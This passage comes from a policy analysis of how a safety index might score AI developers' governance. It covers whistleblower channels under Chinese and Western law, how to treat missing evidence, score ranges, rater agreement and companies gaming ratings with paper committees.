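DeepSeek is unlisted and may not have an audit committee. It could name an office at the CAC or another ministry, state in writing that staff may report dangerous capabilities there, and promise not to dismiss anyone who does. A scorer would want confirmation that the office accepts such reports, since a general hotline could pass a technical warning to someone who doesn't understand it.

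The ethics committee that Chinese rules require could also receive reports. According to Legal 500, the 2025 draft on ethics review for AI became final and took effect in March 2026. The committee would score level 2 as a recipient of reports if executives choose its members and the company adds written protection for people who report, or level 1 without that protection.

### Should a country that punishes political speech get full marks?

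The argument against giving developers in China full marks for whistleblower protection is that earlier reporting channels work better when employees can safely go outside the company as a last resort. A manager who knows that an employee can go to the press has a reason to answer the employee's first email. The Chinese state controls or can silence anyone outside the company who might receive a report. It also buys AI systems and invests in developers, so an engineer who objected to a surveillance system built for the police would have nobody independent to tell.

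A technical warning can become political even when the person giving it doesn't intend it to. On 30 December 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat about a new illness in Wuhan, a hazard that officials needed to know about. Police reprimanded him for spreading false statements and withdrew the reprimand only in March 2020, after he had died of the disease. An engineer who remembers the case may keep quiet even when reporting would be safe.

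Giving every Chinese channel a zero, however, would remove a company's incentive to build a good one. Most people who report a danger tell their employer first, and many never go further. Chinese authorities also have strong reasons to want warnings about cyberattacks, stolen model weights or accidents, and the work-safety laws show that they will protect and even pay people who provide them. American law doesn't generally protect private employees who go to the press either, although the usual penalty there is losing a job or money, as at Meta, rather than prison.

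Each argument holds for a different kind of hazard, so a scorer should record a separate level for each. A well-built channel to independent directors could earn level 3 for technical hazards such as cyberattacks or loss of control. For harm in which the state is the customer or the likely culprit, a channel that ends with a state regulator should get no more than level 1, and an internal channel no more than level 2. Level 4 is unattainable in China for either kind of hazard as long as disclosure to the press can lead to prison.

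## Combining the scores when evidence is missing

Z.ai scored 0 on all 29 items of the whistleblowing analysis, but the zeros have several causes. The Institute's staff missed the parts of a reporting system that Z.ai had published, Chinese law rules out full protection for employees who go to the press, and outsiders do not know what the company does about most of the other items.

### What a zero can mean

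A scorer should record which of four findings lies behind each zero, because each calls for a different entry.

| Finding | Example | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be absent | xAI's benefit corporation status, which a charter amendment ended | 0 |
| Nothing known | Whether DeepSeek has an audit committee | "Not known", with a list of the searches |
| Unavailable in local law | Protection from prosecution for Z.ai staff who give trade secrets to the press | 0 for the staff's protection; left out of the company's own score |
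| Exists but not public | Mistral's whistleblowing policy | 0 for publication; "not known" for quality |

Unpublished policies cause some of the largest distortions. Google and Mistral both keep their whistleblowing policies internal, yet the Future of Life Institute's published scores are 5.6 for Google and 0.5 for Mistral, largely because Google answered survey questions about its policy and Mistral did not. The Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

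A company shouldn't be able to excuse a gap by pointing vaguely to local law. The scorer should name the legal provision and exclude only the protections it prevents the company from offering. For Z.ai, the scorer should exclude protection from prosecution but still score protection from dismissal.

The Institute's reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral in July 2026. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted the lack of reported retaliation. The grading sheet offered letters from A to F, and a reviewer who thought the evidence was insufficient could say so only in a comment. All three companies got an F for governance, which could hide differences between the reviewers' grades. If half the reviewers had given DeepSeek a D (1.0) and half an F (0), the average of 0.5 would still have been an F.

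Giving a developer an F for lack of evidence treats an unknown answer as a "no". Where few retaliation cases would become public, giving it credit because none have been reported is no better supported.

### What earlier ratings chose

Ranking Digital Rights has faced this problem since 2015. It scores internet and telecoms companies on how they treat users' privacy and freedom of expression, and it applies one standard to American, European and Chinese firms. Its governance questions cover oversight by senior managers and whistleblower programmes. Its *Methods & Standards* distinguishes "no", where a company has published something that fails to provide what the question asks for, from "no disclosure found", but both score 0. Questions that don't apply to a company drop out of its average.

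Ranking Digital Rights does not adjust its scores for national law, according to its *2020 Research Process*. A company whose government forbids disclosure gets the same zero as one that chooses not to disclose, and a separate analysis explains how the home country may have affected the result. Ranking Digital Rights has said that China's internet controls have "inescapable consequences" for Chinese companies' scores.

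But the law explained only part of those scores. Ranking Digital Rights' *Chinese internet companies show room for improvement* found clear differences in 2017 between the policies of Baidu and Tencent, which operate under the same rules. In the organization's 2025 ranking, governance scores rose by 21 points at Alibaba, nearly 15 at Tencent and 11 at Baidu. Zhang, in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*, attributes the rises to pressure from investors and geopolitics. Beijing had tightened its control of the industry in the preceding years, so the companies could probably have disclosed more earlier. Comparing two companies under the same law, or one company over time, is a good way to find out how much of a low score the law explains.

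Critics objected that the index rated what companies disclosed and ignored what they did. MacKinnon (2015), the project's director, replied in *Holding the “sovereigns of cyberspace” accountable* that other researchers should investigate hidden practices, and that society should demand disclosure as a minimum. This is a good answer for a transparency index but a weaker one for a safety index, which people will read as a judgment of how safe a company is.

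Institutional Shareholder Services rates companies for investors by ranking them within their own region. It has a library of more than 300 governance factors and uses at most 209 for any one company, depending on the region. ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore* (2026) uses only disclosed data and no estimates. Investors can't use these scores to compare companies in different regions, and Bebchuk and Hamdani's objection about controlling shareholders still applies within each region.

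Another investor rating, described in the *Proxy Scores Methodology Sheet*, does estimate missing scores. It uses the median for the company's industry and region, or a global figure if the region has fewer than six companies in that industry. This would work badly for AI developers. Seven of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* got at least some marks for whistleblowing policy, and the median score among those seven was 4.7. Giving DeepSeek that median would put it level with Meta, even though DeepSeek has published nothing on whistleblowing.

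Investors have also complained that they can't tell whether a company scored low because it performed badly or because it disclosed little. S&P Global lists this among its clients' main concerns and supplies extra information on disclosure to address it. A safety index could do the same by printing the share of "not known" test answers beside each grade.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest labels for missing evidence. It covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. The researchers wrote "none found" when a search had failed, "none" when they had confirmed an absence, and "not applicable" when a question was irrelevant. They found no information for 227 of 1,350 entries. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but they cautioned that the companies' compliance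 might be undocumented. Unlike people who compile a safety index, they did not have to turn the blanks into a grade.

### A score sheet for each criterion

Stelling and colleagues showed how much detail is feasible by publishing a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. A governance index with nine companies and three functions needs only 27 sheets, one for each pair. The sheets for Z.ai might look like this.

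| Field | Structure | Safety team | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Someone outside management can hold back a release | Testers can delay a launch and get bad results to someone able to act | Staff can report a danger without punishment to someone able to act |
| Local arrangement | Board and its audit committee | Safety Center | Anti-corruption mailbox |
| Authority | Yes: general power over the company | Not known | Yes: senior managers can act |
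| Independence | Partly: at least a third of directors are independent | Not known | No: senior managers run it |
| Mandate | Not known | Yes: product safety | Not known: its stated purpose is corruption |
| Information | Not known | Not known | Not known whether staff may hand over test results |
| Durability | Yes: law and listing rules require a board | Not known | Not known |
| Evidence of use | None found | None found | None found |
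| Source | Listing rules; articles of association still to read | Company's survey answer | Company's disclosures, spring 2026 |
| Confidence | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low and high score | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 |

The low score counts every "not known" as "no". The high score counts it as "yes", except that evidence of use stays at "no" until somebody produces a record. If nothing is known about a company, its range is therefore 0 to 3. Z.ai's whistleblowing range stops at 2 because senior managers are known to run the channel.

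Confidence is high if the scorer has read a binding document, medium if the score relies on the company's own account, and low if it relies on press reports or an incomplete search. A written survey answer can raise the low score to 1, which requires only a mandate, but any higher score requires a document. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

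### Adding the law without counting it twice

OpenAI promises an update within 30 days and SB 53 requires monthly updates, but an employee covered by both receives only one set of updates. The scorer should therefore give each item the higher of the company's mark and the law's mark instead of adding them. The table uses the Institute's marks for the companies and assumes that the law covers the employee.

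| Company and item | Company's mark | Law's mark | Employee's protection | Added by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, feedback within three months | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anthropic, feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anthropic, outside ombudsperson | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The scorer has to compare the law and the company's policy item by item. If the scorer took the higher of their two overall averages, a company whose policy filled exactly the gaps in the law would get no credit for it.

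The company's marks and the law's marks should also appear separately, because the combined figure hides what each contributes. OpenAI promised feedback and Anthropic did not, but their employees' protection looks identical in the total. Prospective employees need the total, but judging a company's management requires the company's own marks. Companies would also have little reason to improve a policy if the law already gave them full marks. The legal marks can also disappear without any decision by the company, as when New York removed the whistleblower section from its AI law.

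### Four companies under three rules

The levels in this example are illustrative, and another scorer could reasonably choose different ones. They are based on the evidence about each company's own arrangements and leave out regulators' power over releases.

| Function | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Mistral | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 2–3 | 1–2 | Not known (0–3) | Not known (0–3) |
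| Safety team | 1–2 | 1–2 | Not known (0–3) | 1–3 |
| Whistleblowing: company policy | 2–3 | 1–3 | Not known (0–3) | Not known (0–2) |
| Whistleblowing: local law | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Whistleblowing: better of the two | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3 | 1–2 |

French law gets a 3 because it covers threats to the public interest, and EU rules add a protected route to the AI Office. California gets a 2 because SB 53 covers only some employees. Britain also gets a 2 because its official list of authorities had no AI safety body at the end of 2025. China gets a 1 for the internet regulator's complaint channel.

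Each total is the average of structure, safety team and the combined whistleblowing level, with equal weights.

| Company | Unknown as zero | Unknown left out | Unknown as a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.67 (1st) | 1.67 (2nd) | 1.67–2.67 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.33 (2nd) | 1.33 (3rd) | 1.33–2.33 |
| Mistral | 1.00 (3rd) | 3.00 (1st) | 1.00–3.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.67 (4th) | 1.00 (4th) | 0.67–2.67 |

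Leaving out the unknowns moves Mistral from third place to first. Its score then depends entirely on French whistleblower law, the only thing the scorer knows. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each drop a place because their documented arrangements are imperfect.

This rule also rewards secrecy. Suppose Mistral published its articles of association and they showed that nobody outside management could hold back a release. Structure would become a documented 0, and Mistral's total would fall from 3.00 to 1.50. If unknowns counted as zero, publishing the articles would not change Mistral's total, and disclosure could raise a company's total but never lower it.

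Counting unknowns as zero penalizes companies that publish little and makes it look as if someone had examined them and found nothing. The range avoids this. It also shows that the totals can't establish that any company is ahead of another, since all four ranges overlap.

Scoring each function separately allows two firmer conclusions that averaging the scores would hide. On whistleblowing, Mistral is ahead of Z.ai and at least level with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On structure, Anthropic is at least level with Google DeepMind.

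A scorer can use a wide range, such as Mistral's, to decide where to look next. Z.ai's articles of association are on the Hong Kong exchange's website, and reading them and the committee charters would take a few hours. If these documents gave nobody responsibility for harm from models, Z.ai's range would shrink to 0.67–1.67 and Anthropic would score at least as high, which would settle a comparison that the survey left open.

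The index should therefore publish the range for each function and for the total. If a regulator or customer needs a single number before relying on a company, the low end is the right one because it counts only points backed by evidence.

### Two raters and some fictional companies

At least two people should score each company, including one who knows its legal system. A Chinese corporate lawyer will know what an audit committee can do, while a rater who scores every company is more likely to notice if Z.ai gets credit for something that Meta didn't.

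Ranking Digital Rights has a second team check the first team's answers, and its staff then compare the answers to each question across all companies. It also invites companies to comment, but changes a score only if they can point to a public document. According to Ranking Digital Rights, the Chinese companies hardly ever replied for years, until Alibaba and Baidu gave feedback on the 2025 edition. Staufer and colleagues also had a second person review every entry, and resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350. People who check an existing answer tend to agree with it more often than people who answer the question independently, so raters of a safety index should finish their own scores before they see anyone else's.

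The simplest measure of agreement is the share of matching answers. It flatters raters who both write "not known" most of the time, because they will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The four companies, three functions and six tests produce 72 answers. Suppose the raters agree on 58 of them, or 81%, and each uses "not known" for 60% of answers, "yes" for 25% and "no" for 15%. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 0.45. Kappa is 0.65, which means the raters achieved about two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

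The disagreements are more useful than the statistic. If one rater has read a document that the other missed, sharing it should resolve the disagreement. If both have read the same clause and still disagree, the index should widen the range to include both scores and print the reasons. It should not average the scores, because averaging a 1 and a 3 would produce a 2, which neither rater believes is right.

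Raters can also apply different standards without realising it. Survey researchers deal with this by asking everyone to rate the same short fictional cases, which they call anchoring vignettes. Three would be enough to start with:

- A committee of outsiders receives test results two weeks before each launch and can block it. Its rules cover harm to the public, and executives can't change them or replace the members. It has not yet objected to a release. (Level 3)
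- A committee has the same remit, test results and power to block a launch, but the founder who runs the company can dismiss its members. (Level 2)
- A committee has the remit and the power on paper, but nobody sends it the test results. (Level 1)

Each case should have two versions with identical facts, one about a board committee in Delaware and the other about a party committee in Shenzhen. A rater who gives the two versions different levels is reacting to the committee's name.

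The same cases would make editions easier to compare. If the panels of December 2025 and July 2026 had both scored them, the Institute could have estimated how much of the fall in the Chinese companies' governance grades came from stricter reviewers.

### Does the ranking depend on one judgment?

The most disputed decision in a score is often whether a local arrangement counts as equivalent. The scorer should recalculate the totals with each disputed arrangement scored one level higher, one level lower, and not credited, and report every pair of companies whose ranking order changes.

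In the example, with unknowns counted as zero, the companies have 5, 4, 3 and 2 points before averaging. Moving any single score by one level can produce a tie between neighbours but can't reverse their order. But if French law earns no credit, Mistral drops from 3 points to 0 and finishes behind Z.ai. Mistral's third place therefore depends on one judgment about equivalence, and the index should include a note about this beside the ranking.

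The weights should be treated the same way. If whistleblowing counted for half the total and each of the other two functions for a quarter, Mistral would tie with Google DeepMind at 1.50.

Ranking Digital Rights has reported such effects. Its *2019 RDR Index methodology* states that corrections to the previous year's scores changed no company's position, and its public dataset gives the reason for each correction.

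### Paper committees and unused hotlines

Companies respond to ratings, and documents are the easiest thing for them to change. Alibaba's score rose 21 points because of new policies and disclosures. Zhang asks whether such improvements will last or are only a short-term response to investors, which can't be determined from the score alone.

Criteria based on legal form are the easiest to satisfy this way. ISS STOXX has added factors on whether the board supervises AI, whether any directors have expertise in it, and whether the company discloses its policy on using it. A company could meet all three by amending a committee's charter, recruiting one director and publishing a few pages, even if the committee had never seen a test result.

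On the functional scale, such a committee fails on evidence of use and can't reach level 4. A scorer should also ask for the agenda or minutes of its last few meetings before a major release, with confidential details removed. If the company has launched several models but has no record that the committee examined any of them, the committee also fails the information test and drops to level 1. A new committee that has not yet been through a launch can keep its level until the next edition.

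An unused hotline is harder to judge, because staff may have no concerns, not know about the hotline or not trust it. The company can supply the number of reports and how quickly it answered them, and an outside firm can ask staff whether they would use the hotline. With the company's permission, an auditor could also submit a test report about a fictional model and see who replies and how quickly. A hotline that nobody answers should get no credit, even if the policy behind it is good.

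Companies can also stage evidence of use. A chief executive who knows a delay earns a point could schedule a launch just so the safety lead can postpone it by a day. The record should date from the time of the decision, identify the test result that prompted the decision and show what the executives had wanted to do. A new safeguard or a narrower release counts as much as a delay, so a company doesn't have to hold up a safe model to earn the top level.
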